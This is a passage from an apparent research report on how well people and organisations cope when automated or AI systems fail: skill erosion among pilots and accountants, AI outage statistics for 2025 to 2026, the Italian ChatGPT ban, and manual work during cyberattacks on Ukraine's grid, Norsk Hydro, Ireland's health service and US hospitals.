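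This is a reason not to rely on seniority when choosing who should take over if the AI system fails. Someone with twenty years in the job may be a worse choice than a colleague with five years who did the work by hand last week. Staff records usually show length of service, but a manager would need to know when each person last did the task unaided.

Haslbeck and Hoermann selected the pilots at random but did not randomly assign how much they practised. Long-haul and short-haul pilots fly different aircraft on different schedules, and pilots who are good at flying by hand may also choose to do it more often. Automation is also not the only reason for the lack of practice, because long flights would mean fewer landings even without an autopilot. The studies therefore provide fairly good evidence that skill is correlated with recent practice, but weaker evidence of how much automation itself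 reduces skill.

Casner and colleagues found that pilots' manual control skills lasted relatively well, but these skills could still get worse without practice. The study, with 16 pilots, was also too small to reveal a moderate difference between those who practised often and those who didn't.

In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's study as an example of a similar effect in another field. The comparison is loose because the long-haul pilots had little recent practice at landing by hand, while the Polish doctors were doing unaided colonoscopies every week.

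### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of an accounting firm whose staff had for years left all accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, to conventional software. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants discovered that they could no longer do the work themselves.

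Part of that work is calculating depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company uses it. For example, a machine that costs €12,000 and lasts five years might lose €2,400 of its value each year. If the company sells it after three years for €5,000, the accountant has to know that €4,800 is still on the books and record a profit of €200. Software can do all this once somebody enters the purchase and the sale, so a person who only makes those entries gets no practice in the reasoning.

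According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, the accountants became complacent as they relied more on the software. They paid less attention to what it was doing, made less effort to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. Their understanding weakened, which gave them even more reason to rely on the software. Managers became complacent too. Because the software continued to produce the figures, neither they nor the accountants had much reason to notice the loss of skill.

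To recover, the accountants had to relearn the work while still responsible for it. Having written rules for depreciation probably helped, since people can look them up and check their answers against old accounts. Recovery could be much harder in work that depends on unrecorded judgement.

The case is strong evidence that a firm can lose the ability to do a task without noticing, but weaker evidence about how often or how quickly this happens. It covers a single firm, and the researchers had no tests of the accountants' skill from before the software arrived. After years of automation, some of the staff had probably never done the calculations by hand, so their problem would be never-skilling (not learning a skill) rather than deskilling (losing one).

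### What carries over to current AI

The accounting case is probably the most relevant to AI agents, even though the software was not an AI system. An agent that writes a program or prepares a set of accounts takes over most of the task, as the asset software did, so people lose most of their practice. The colonoscopy system, by contrast, only marks places on a screen, and the doctor still steers the camera, searches the bowel and removes any growths.

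People could lose skills more slowly or more quickly with current AI systems than with that software. Software that applies fixed rules to depreciation gives its users little reason to check it. AI systems make more varied mistakes, and correcting them gives people some practice, at least until the systems become very reliable. But AI covers a much wider range of work than the asset software did, so a firm could lose many skills at once and have few people left who could teach them.

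Pilots may hold on to their skills better than most office workers. Airlines regularly train and test them, and a pilot who flies an approach badly by hand gets immediate feedback. An accountant who has forgotten how to record the sale of a machine gets no such feedback as long as the software does it.

Hospitals also have an unusually good measure of unaided performance. Laboratories confirm which growths are adenomas, so a hospital that records detection rates separately for work with and without AI could notice a fall of several percentage points within months. The accounting firm had no comparable measure and discovered that its staff had lost skills only after the software was gone.

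## Outage records and what happens to work when AI is withdrawn

The accounting firm lost its software permanently, whereas AI outages usually end within hours. Outages therefore mostly show whether work can wait, and only sometimes whether people can do it themselves. A ban or the withdrawal of a model can last much longer and is a harder test, but researchers have studied far fewer of these cases.

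### How often AI services fail

Wenbin Wu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built the registry *AIDA* from 8,189 incident reports on status pages, in news stories and in engineers' accounts. Merging duplicates left 5,868 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Primary sources confirm only about half of these, but nearly all the unconfirmed ones concern cloud and developer platforms. Primary sources confirm 2,923 of the 3,085 incidents for the 17 companies that train their own AI models.

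To measure lost time, Wu counts only disruptions that lasted between one and 24 hours and affected services developers use, such as coding agents and the API (the connection through which other software sends requests to a model). The shares and averages in the table are calculated from Wu's totals.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents of any length | 727 | 650 |
| Developer disruptions of 1 to 24 hours | 303 | 175 |
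| Total length of those disruptions | 838.2 hours | 887.0 hours |
| Average length | 2.8 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Share of a 15,600-hour period | 5.4% | 5.7% |

Anthropic's services failed more often than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's failed for longer. The shares are approximate. Counting disruptions up to 28 October 2026 against a 15,600-hour period that ends on 12 October makes them slightly too high, while leaving out short incidents makes them too low. For example, the 48-minute disruption to Claude's website, API and programming tool on 21 July 2026, recorded in Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), would be too short to count.

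These hours also include degraded service, which is much less serious than a total outage. A typical status notice reports "elevated errors", meaning that only some requests fail. If a tenth of requests failed during Anthropic's 838 hours, about 0.5 percent of customers' requests would have failed over the whole period, and customers could have retried many of those successfully.

Many failures also affect only some customers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. About 96 percent affected a single endpoint, the address to which customers send requests for a particular model. Customers who depended on that endpoint may have lost service entirely while others were unaffected.

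### Why they fail

In *AIDA*, 95 percent of suppliers' status reports give no root cause. Among disruptions with a stated cause, outside cloud suppliers account for 27 percent, deployment or configuration changes for 20 percent, overload for 19 percent, software bugs for 15 percent and network routing for 14 percent. If 5 percent of the 709 developer disruptions at all 17 companies had a stated cause, these percentages would describe about 35 cases. Suppliers may also be more willing to explain failures that were someone else's fault.

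Internal records avoid some of this bias. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. They attribute 27.2 percent of serious incidents to infrastructure, 24.5 percent to configuration, 21.5 percent to code bugs, 14.1 percent to customers' misuse of the service and 12.7 percent to operators' errors. Configuration, code and operators' errors account for almost 59 percent. A competitor would not normally make the same mistake at the same moment, so a second supplier should be a good backup for most of these failures.

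Whether a second AI supplier would help in an outage can depend on where the fault starts, as two outages at OpenAI illustrate. In one, OpenAI installed a configuration update that was incompatible with an internal service, and users had trouble logging in during two periods of the same night. A customer with a contract with another AI supplier could have moved its work there. OpenAI (2026) attributes the other outage, on 23 July 2026, to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. Services had initially recovered by 11:16, but the provider's automatic defences against traffic-flooding attacks then caused a second wave of disruption, and full recovery took until about 2:26 p.m. A second AI supplier that relied on the same provider in the same region might have failed too.

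### How often two suppliers should fail together

If failures at Anthropic and OpenAI were independent, the expected overlap would be the length of the period multiplied by both shares:

15,600 × (838.2 / 15,600) × (887.0 / 15,600) ≈ 48 hours

A company able to switch between the two suppliers would have found both degraded for 48 hours in 21 months, about 0.3 percent of the period, compared with well over 800 hours for either one alone. Even if the true overlap were three times as long, having a second supplier would still have cut the affected time by more than 80 percent.

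The actual overlap is probably longer than the 48 hours expected by chance. AI companies share cloud suppliers, and their services may all fail more often during working hours, when demand is high and engineers release changes. Wu has published the registry, so anyone could measure the overlap.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed, the trouble at the three companies lasted roughly as follows, in Pacific time:

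| Company | Start | End | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 to 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:00 a.m. | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| OpenAI | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | Routing error, fixed at 8:17, then a second period of errors |

The sources differ slightly on the times. ITPro puts Anthropic's first notice at 6:23, while Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), a copy of the company's status log, puts it at 6:26. ITPro reports that OpenAI closed its incident at 9:15, but Engadget and Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026) give 9:55.

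All three companies had problems at the same time for at most an hour and a half. *AIDA* gives a combined total of 575.3 hours for six companies, including Grok's developer. If Grok's developer accounted for all of those hours, the most it could have had, independent failures would overlap at all three companies for about 1.8 hours over the 21 months. If it accounted for only a sixth of them, the overlap would be about 18 minutes. The observed overlap could therefore be a coincidence, but a fairly unlikely one.

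A shared data centre is the most natural explanation for the outages at Anthropic and SpaceXAI, though neither company has confirmed the link. The outages started within minutes of each other, and ITPro had reported in May that Anthropic was renting all the computing capacity at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from other companies, including Amazon and Google, and it recovered about 45 minutes before Grok did. It may have moved work to those suppliers or had a separate fault.

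OpenAI's failure fits this explanation less well. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally. A rush of users from Claude and Grok would fit the timing, but a routing error can happen without one. Such a rush might better explain the second period of errors. Xinhua reports only that OpenAI resolved those errors after "mitigation measures".

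Extra demand can make a failure worse. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which 100 AI agents received an error from a supplier. All of them retried after the same fixed delay, so their requests kept arriving together and exceeding the supplier's limit. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault lasted only a moment. Programmers can reduce this risk by making each agent wait a random time before retrying. Companies that all switch automatically to the same second supplier could cause a similar surge, though nobody has shown that this happened on 3 September.

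### Failures that no status page shows

A registry of outages leaves out most silent failures, because suppliers don't report problems they haven't noticed. Internal records give a better idea of how common these failures are. Of the serious Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, 14.5 percent involved invalid output from a service that otherwise appeared to work. Most of these were drops in the quality of answers, and the rest were faults in the filters that block harmful content. Worn-out processors can also fail silently, returning gibberish without reporting an error.

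Customers and engineers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in its other cloud services. The AI incidents also took about 70 percent longer to fix. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the services being immature, since almost half were still in development or preview. In a later study by Ranganathan and colleagues, monitors detected about 74 percent of incidents. That may reflect better monitoring, but the study covered only serious failures in one system, so the figures are not directly comparable.

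A gateway, which sends a company's requests to several AI suppliers and can switch between them when one fails, protects against outages but can introduce silent failures of its own. Pandey and Singh, of the company Metriqual, found a gateway that sometimes lost part of a conversation. Two processes handling the same conversation would each read its stored history, add a new exchange and save the result. The second save erased the exchange added by the first process. The model then answered from an incomplete history, but every request returned a success code.

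They discovered the fault only because they were measuring whether the model stayed consistent over a long conversation. In another case, a gateway mixed up the instructions for two separate actions, which made both unusable. Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures in such systems are silent, but their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so it can't support a claim about failures in general. They also discuss suppliers quietly replacing a model with a cheaper version, but say they found no case with good enough evidence to include.

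Silent failures complicate the return to service after an outage. Johnny Yu of IDC told ITPro that organisations should check an AI system's output for a while after recovery, because the same input does not always produce the same result. Checking it requires someone who can recognise a wrong answer. If a company's only experienced staff spent the outage clearing urgent cases by hand, they may be too busy to check the output when the system comes back.

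### What customers lose in an outage

Companies have published very little about their losses from AI outages. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, describes developers joking about having to "actually write code" when Claude failed on 2 June 2026. It lists slower programming, unresponsive customer-service bots and stalled data processing among the effects of such outages. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that downtime can cost revenue and productivity. Neither source gives figures for these losses.

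Economists have tried to infer the effects of AI outages from public data. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to study investors' trading, and Paydarzarnaghi and Rakowski (2026) studied financial markets during OpenAI outages. As *AIDA* points out, a change in total trading can't show whether an outage stopped people from writing trading software, stopped the software from running, or both.

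Wu separated the two by studying traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. They run programs, or bots, that make money from price differences and other opportunities in a chain's markets. The blockchain records when a trader releases a new bot as well as every trade the bot makes. Wu estimated how the number of traders releasing a bot changed with the length of a disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic. In simplified form, the model for the day of the disruption is

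expected number of traders = normal number × e^(βH)

where H is the number of hours of disruption and β measures the effect of each hour. The normal number allows for the day of the week and the month. For an eight-hour disruption, e^(8β) is 0.67, so a third fewer traders released a bot that day. That works out at about 5 percent fewer for each hour. A three-hour disruption, about the average length at Anthropic, would reduce the number by about 14 percent.

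Releases were at 82 percent of normal on the second day, 66 percent on the third and 123 percent on the fourth. Wu suggests that the outage also delayed programs at an earlier stage, which traders then finished and released on the fourth day. Over the four days, releases were down by about 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 30.6 percent, so the outage may have prevented very little work, although it clearly delayed some.

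Several checks support the link with AI. The same traders released about as many other programs as usual, which makes a general slowdown less likely. Allowing for simultaneous failures at cloud companies hardly changed the result. On Base, another blockchain, traders' new programs fell to 76% of the normal number during OpenAI's outages. But that measure includes programs unrelated to trading, and the number of new bots on Base did not fall when outages at all the AI companies were counted together.

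Bots that traders had already released kept working during outages. Trades exploiting price differences ran at 0.99 of their normal rate (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.02), as expected, because the bots have to decide in milliseconds and a call to a language model takes seconds. The traders had used AI to write bots that could run without it. A firm that uses AI to write its payroll program can also still pay its staff during an outage, while a firm whose AI agent runs the payroll may not be able to.

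Trading did fall in one area, the sale of collateral held against loans that have become too risky. Bots also compete to make these sales, which ran at between a fifth and a half of their usual rate during the outages in Wu's main comparisons. Such sales come in bursts when prices move, so the outages may have coincided with quiet markets. Wu's checks did not settle whether they had, and the paper leaves the fall unexplained.

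Wu's data don record how anyone performs without AI, so they can't show whether new bots fell because traders chose to wait or because they had to. Someone who could write a bot by hand may sensibly wait if they expect Claude to return that afternoon. Traders who had to wait had not necessarily lost the skill. The number of traders who release programs more than tripled between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and some of the newcomers may never have been able to write a bot without AI.

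### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

In 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (*Beyond Code*, 2025) used the ban to study 88,022 software developers in Italy, France and Portugal who used GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. They followed the developers from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Comparing the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries removes the effect of anything that happened in all three.

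When a ban cut developers in Italy off from ChatGPT, their code-writing activity fell by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent. Discussion and review of other people's work rose by 9.6 percent once ChatGPT returned. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that evasion of the ban, through other chatbots or software that hid users' location, was unlikely to have changed the results much.

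The study calls the use of new languages "skill acquisition", but it measures which languages developers tried, not whether they could use them without AI. Developers may have tried more languages because ChatGPT wrote the unfamiliar parts. People can try more new things while understanding each one less, so the result is compatible with Shen and Tamkin's finding that AI users learned less about a new library.

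According to Bonabi and colleagues, an earlier study of the same ban (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work on GitHub. The study compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it started. Developers closed fewer reported problems, but the less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues studied a longer period and found instead that ChatGPT mainly raised beginners' output.

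The studies covered different periods, which probably explains part of their disagreement. In the first four days, developers could finish work that was already well under way. Beginners might also have spent less time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes at first, then got stuck on problems they could not solve alone, though this is a guess. The studies also measured developers' work in different ways.

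Wu found a large fall within a day, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found almost nothing in four days. The difference in populations is a likelier explanation than the length of the loss. ChatGPT was only a few months old when Italy banned it, and many of the developers on GitHub presumably didn't use it. If a fifth of them did (an invented figure), an average fall of 6.4 percent would mean a fall of 32 percent among users, which is close to Wu's result for bots. An average over everyone can therefore hide a large loss for those who depend on AI. Current coding agents also do far more of the work than ChatGPT did in 2023, so an equivalent ban today would probably cause a larger loss.

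### People who kept working, and people who put it off

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. *AIDA* reports that these staff kept their faster pace during outages, which suggests that they had learned better routines from the assistant.

This is among the best evidence that using AI can improve a human fallback, but the effect depends on the kind of job. The assistant suggested replies, and the staff still handled each conversation themselves, so they could see a good answer to a common question, use it and remember it. A programmer whose agent writes and tests a whole feature may see very little of how the agent solved the problem. Better routines also don't help a company that has kept too few people to answer its customers.

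In another study, people without AI often put work off. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 10 frequent users of language models in South Korea to do without them for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

Several participants delayed or dropped tasks. One stopped polishing emails in English and decided they didn't have to be perfect. Others found web searches tiresome. Participants often underestimated how long work would take without AI. The English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. The developer said he couldn't "even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding it.

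Participants also described benefits of working without AI. They said they understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and two found other people more helpful than the AI. All participants felt that using AI had held back their skills, but Oh and colleagues prefer to interpret the difficulties as signs that people had adapted their routines to a tool. The study can't show which explanation is right because it included no test of what participants could do before they started using AI.

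The diary study may exaggerate how dependent most workers are, since the researchers recruited people who already relied heavily on AI. It may also understate the effect of a real outage, because participants knew when AI would return, could leave the study at any time, and could avoid signing up in a difficult week. One said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due.

Unlike the diary writers, who could put off an assignment, the support staff had customers waiting for answers and had to carry on. They were also doing a task they practised all day. If people can wait for the AI instead of struggling through a task, a short outage may reveal little about whether they could do the task at all.

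### When a supplier withdraws a model

An AI company can retire a model, restrict its use or end a customer's access. The customer then needs a permanent replacement, because waiting won't help. There is little evidence on how well customers cope. Wu looked at six public announcements about AI quotas and access in 2026, but the traders in the study released programs too irregularly for the data to show much.

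Switching to a replacement model takes some preparation. According to ITPro, Yu suggests that a company keep its own copies of prompts and outputs, but doubts that it can simply transfer an existing conversation or login credentials to another supplier. Thoughtworks says that models give different results, so a company needs a set of tests for each one it might use. These tests take work to maintain, and the company may never need them.

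Thoughtworks also suggests buying the same model through another host. This avoids most differences in output and should help when one host has an outage, but it may be useless if the model's developer withdraws it everywhere. Nobody can remotely switch off a freely downloadable model on a company's own computers, but the company has to run it, and it may be weaker than the model it replaces.

### From hours to weeks

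Work that can wait an afternoon can become a serious problem if it is delayed for a month. Suppose a team receives 100 cases a day and completes all of them with AI but only 60 without it. A one-day outage leaves 40 unfinished cases. If the team can complete ten extra cases a day once the AI returns, it catches up in four days. An outage of 20 working days leaves 800 unfinished cases, which take another 80 working days to clear. Customers may not tolerate a delay of several months.

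Quality may also change the longer an outage lasts. For a few hours, a company can give the difficult cases to its two most experienced people and postpone the rest. Over several weeks, everyone has to handle difficult cases, including people who have never done so without AI. After an attack, the most experienced people may also have to check the AI system's past work.

Some losses shrink as an outage continues, because people regain skills through practice, managers move staff to where they are needed, and the company can find another supplier. Output per person may therefore be lowest on the first day. Short outages end before these adjustments can happen, so estimates based on them can overstate as well as understate the losses from a long outage.

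A company could learn more by switching off the AI for one team for two or three weeks. The team could not postpone all its work for that long, and its manager could record the backlog, the errors and the speed of recovery. The trial would need to include a busy period and the tasks that staff least want to do alone to be informative. During the trial, the company would lose part of the AI's benefit, and customers would bear any extra delays or mistakes.

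## Attacks and faults that forced a return to manual work

Few companies would switch off a working system for weeks to see how their staff managed, but attacks and faulty updates have suddenly forced some to work without one. The four cases below involved conventional computer systems, not AI. These systems sent commands to equipment, stored records and carried messages, while people still made most of the professional decisions.

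These cases may make manual work look easier than it would be after the loss of an AI system. A nurse who loses access to electronic records still knows how to care for patients, but people who have left a whole job to an AI agent may not know how to do it. In another way, the cases may make manual work look harder, because the staff at Norsk Hydro and in Ireland also lost most of their other computer systems, which a company would normally keep if only its AI supplier failed.

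### Ukraine's electricity distributors, 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to part of Ukraine by taking over the control systems of its electricity distributors and disconnecting substations. These systems, known as SCADA, let a dispatcher in a control room monitor and switch equipment at distant substations. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes workers at three companies who could only watch the attack.

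One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations from about 3:35 p.m., according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Nearly 225,000 customers lost power across all the affected areas, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

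The control software was still infected, so the companies restored power without it. Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers, the large switches that connect the lines. SANS reports that they restored all services within three to six hours, which puts the loss at between 675,000 and 1.35 million customer-hours of electricity. That figure leaves out the cost of repairs and of running the grid by hand. Manual operation continued after power returned, and CCDCOE notes that the affected equipment kept operating under constraints.

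The crews needed breakers that still worked and could be closed by hand, and they needed to know how to close them safely. Enough crews also had to be within reach. Suppose each substation takes a crew an hour, including travel. Ten crews could restore 30 substations in three hours, but three crews would need ten hours. A company could easily end up with too few crews once dispatchers can do the switching remotely.

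SANS warns that utilities which rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually. This is a reasonable judgement, but it is untested, because nobody attacked a more automated grid in the same way. Automation can also shorten ordinary power cuts, when the control software still works and a dispatcher can close a breaker without sending a crew. A utility that kept extra crews only for attacks would have to pay them through many years of storms and routine faults in which it might not need them all.

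### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can use them, and the attackers demand money for the key. To stop the attack from spreading, Hydro isolated its computer network, and its plants had to manage without it.

Hydro says that its bauxite and alumina, primary metal, rolled products and energy businesses produced close to normal amounts by using labour-intensive workarounds and manual procedures. Extruded Solutions, which makes aluminium components to customers' specifications, had the most serious disruption and the largest financial losses. According to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*, manufacturing sites had trouble connecting to their production systems, and several plants stopped temporarily.

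The difference probably has a lot to do with what the plants make. Extruded Solutions has more than 30,000 customers in 40 countries. A worker may know how to run an extrusion press but still need to know which shape to make next, how many pieces the customer ordered and where to send them. If that information is stored only on computers that nobody can use, more practice at running the press won't help. A plant that makes much the same metal every day needs less of this information.

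Norsk Hydro staff found some of what they needed in paper manuals from filing cabinets. BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* relays an account by Microsoft, which assisted with the recovery. Employees photographed paper warnings and sent them to the sites by phone, local printers produced notices, and former employees who remembered the older processes came back to help.

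The returning employees are good evidence that old skills can be useful years later, but they are not a dependable fallback. Hydro had not paid to keep their knowledge current, and it was lucky that they were alive, willing and close enough to come. Bainbridge had warned that later generations of operators would lack these skills. If the attack had come twenty years later, Hydro might have found nobody who had ever run a plant by hand.

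Estimates of how much work Hydro managed to do are vague. *Cyber Attack on Norsk Hydro*, by Awen Collective, which sells industrial security, reported more than two weeks after the attack that some parts of the business still relied on manual operations and were only 85 percent as effective as usual. Egil Hogna, who ran Extruded Solutions, said during the recovery that it was getting "very close to our normal output". Hogna had good reason to reassure customers, and output alone leaves out the extra labour. If a plant makes 95 percent of its usual output with 20 percent more working hours, for example, its output per hour falls to 79 percent of normal.

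Hydro lost hundreds of millions of Norwegian kroner. Manual work kept much of the company going while Hydro checked and cleaned every computer and server and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backup copies. Without those copies, staff would have had to work manually for much longer.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

The attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) affected a whole country's hospitals at once. It started in March 2021, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The attackers spent eight weeks inside the network before running ransomware in the early hours of 14 May. The HSE then shut down all its computer systems, including ones the attackers had not encrypted.

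PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, reports that staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. Many recorded care with pen and paper, and staff communicated by mobile phone, by fax and in person. The HSE had planned for pandemics, bad weather and terrorist attacks, but had always assumed that its infrastructure would keep working. It had no list of which clinical systems to restore first.

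Emergency care continued, but hospitals did far less of everything else. At one stage of the recovery, outpatient appointments ran at about half their normal level of up to 14,000 a day, according to the Irish Examiner's *Outpatient appointments at just 50% of normal levels*. BreakingNews.ie's *HSE cyberattack people warned of widespread cancellations* reported that one group of seven hospitals cancelled 10,000 appointments in the first week and expected to cancel as many in the second. Another group cancelled about 10,000 outpatient appointments and scheduled procedures in all, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Irish Oireachtas (2021).

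Laboratories and scanners were especially hard to run on paper. A radiographer, for example, could still take an X-ray but could not compare it with the patient's earlier ones or send it to another hospital. Rob Landers of the Irish Hospital Consultants Association said that laboratories and scanners managed only about 5 percent of normal activity for three to four weeks (press report reposted in Dissent's *Ie: Delayed cancer diagnoses fears over HSE cyberattack backlog*, 2021). Landers speaks for doctors who want more resources, so his figure may be too low.

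Inpatient activity at Ireland's children's hospitals was down 40 percent in May and 28 percent in June, according to the Medical Independent's *Cyberattack had catastrophic effect on CHI services*. The cyberattack came almost halfway through May, so if activity was normal until then, it must have fallen by about 69 percent for the rest of the month.

Radiotherapy stopped at five centres. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) reports that the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients. Even skilled staff could not deliver radiation with the machines shut down, so the fallback was another provider whose machines still worked.

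Using paper records also created extra work. Staff gave many patients temporary record numbers, which they later had to match to existing files. Handovers became harder, and staff may have left out some information because they didn't have the usual on-screen prompts. Two months after the attack, one hospital group still had five teams typing up paper records. The HSE lost some records from the period when it worked mostly on paper, according to another answer published by the Oireachtas (2021).

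Recovery took 130 days. A month after the attack, the HSE had decrypted about 47 percent of its servers, and by 21 September it had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. The attackers had demanded almost $20 million. The HSE did not pay, but they released a decryption key six days after the attack. PwC thinks recovery would very likely have taken considerably longer without the key. Staff might then have had to work on paper well into the winter.

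The HSE recorded €37 million of running costs and €14 million of capital costs from the attack in 2021. This is only part of the total, because it leaves out the independent hospitals that the state funds, and the HSE could not say how much staff time went into keeping paper records and typing them up. That time could easily have cost about as much as everything the HSE recorded. If 50,000 of its 130,000 staff each lost an hour a day for 30 working days, at €30 an hour, the cost would be €45 million. The HSE also expects to spend almost €657 million over seven years on better security, but much of that would have been worth spending even without the attack.

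The Department of Health and Beaumont Hospital in Dublin avoided most of this harm because they noticed the intruders before the ransomware ran. The department had tendered for a monitoring service that cost €61,000 for three years. It still spent about €650,000 on its immediate response, though this is not directly comparable with the HSE's spending because the department is much smaller. But early detection clearly protected it better than skill at working on paper would have.

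### Deaths in hospitals hit by ransomware

The Irish figures cover appointments and euros but don't show whether patients died because of the attack. Researchers have studied this in the United States, where there have been enough attacks to compare hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describes 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

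After a ransomware attack, the number of patients hospitals treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Most care therefore continued, but the average includes attacks that caused little or no disruption, so it understates the effect of serious ones.

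To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack started, since hospitals could not have chosen these patients with the attack in mind. They compared them with patients who went home or died in the five weeks before. People with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day and are usually sicker, so the two groups would differ even without an attack. To correct for this, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals.

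Before adjustment, the death rate at attacked hospitals was 3.95 percentage points higher among patients present on the day of the attack than among those who had already left. At comparison hospitals it was 2.77 points higher. The difference of 1.18 points is the estimated effect of the attack. Adjusting for patients' age, illness, intensive care and other characteristics raises it only slightly, to 1.27 points.

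The table gives the adjusted estimates by Neprash and colleagues for two sets of comparison hospitals. The 95 percent ranges are calculated from their standard errors.

| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate in hospital | Increase during an attack | 95% range | Increase without the two largest attacks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 points | 0.4 to 2.1 | 1.15 points | 0.0 to 2.3 |
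| Hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later | 3.64% | 1.40 points | 0.5 to 2.3 | 1.26 points | 0.1 to 2.4 |

The increases are 34 and 38 percent of the average death rate. That is about 13 or 14 additional deaths for every 1,000 patients in hospital when an attack begins, though the true number could be as low as 4 or as high as 23. Without the two largest attacks, the estimates are smaller and less certain, but still above zero.

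In the working paper, however, McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. The attacks may have hastened deaths that would have happened within a few weeks anyway. Or they may have delayed discharges, as happened in Ireland, so that some patients died in hospital rather than at home. The 30-day figures may also have been too noisy to reveal an increase of about one point. The working paper's estimated increases in deaths in hospital were also lower, at 21 and 36 percent, and the first was only marginally significant.

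More severe attacks seem to have done more harm. In the working paper, the death rate rose by between 1.28 and 1.87 points in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. Patients admitted during the first week of an attack also had a higher death rate, by about half a point. This is harder to interpret, because hospitals under attack took 26 percent fewer patients by ambulance and may have sent the most difficult cases elsewhere.

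The number of clinicians at work did not change noticeably during the attacks, so a shortage of trained people probably doesn't explain the additional deaths, if those deaths are real. Lost information and equipment seem more likely causes, since revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44 percent in the first week. This weakens the case for a human fallback, because staff who know how to treat patients without computers still can't see earlier test results when the systems are down.

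The study compares attacked hospitals with other hospitals, so it estimates the harm that remained after staff had done what they could by hand. It is fairly good evidence that manual work did not prevent all the harm, but only indirect evidence that manual work reduced it, because the study can't show how many more patients would have died without that work.

Neighbouring hospitals also served as backup, taking in nearly all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat. The study found no significant rise in deaths among the neighbours' existing patients, though it could not rule out an increase of up to about 0.4 points at other hospitals in the same region. This works only when the neighbours' own systems are still running. In Ireland, patients could not simply go to the next public hospital, because it was probably on the same network.

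### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), published the same day, described the outage as non-malicious and said its effects on hospitals varied. The affected hospitals were exposed to the outage because they used CrowdStrike's software to protect their computers from attackers.

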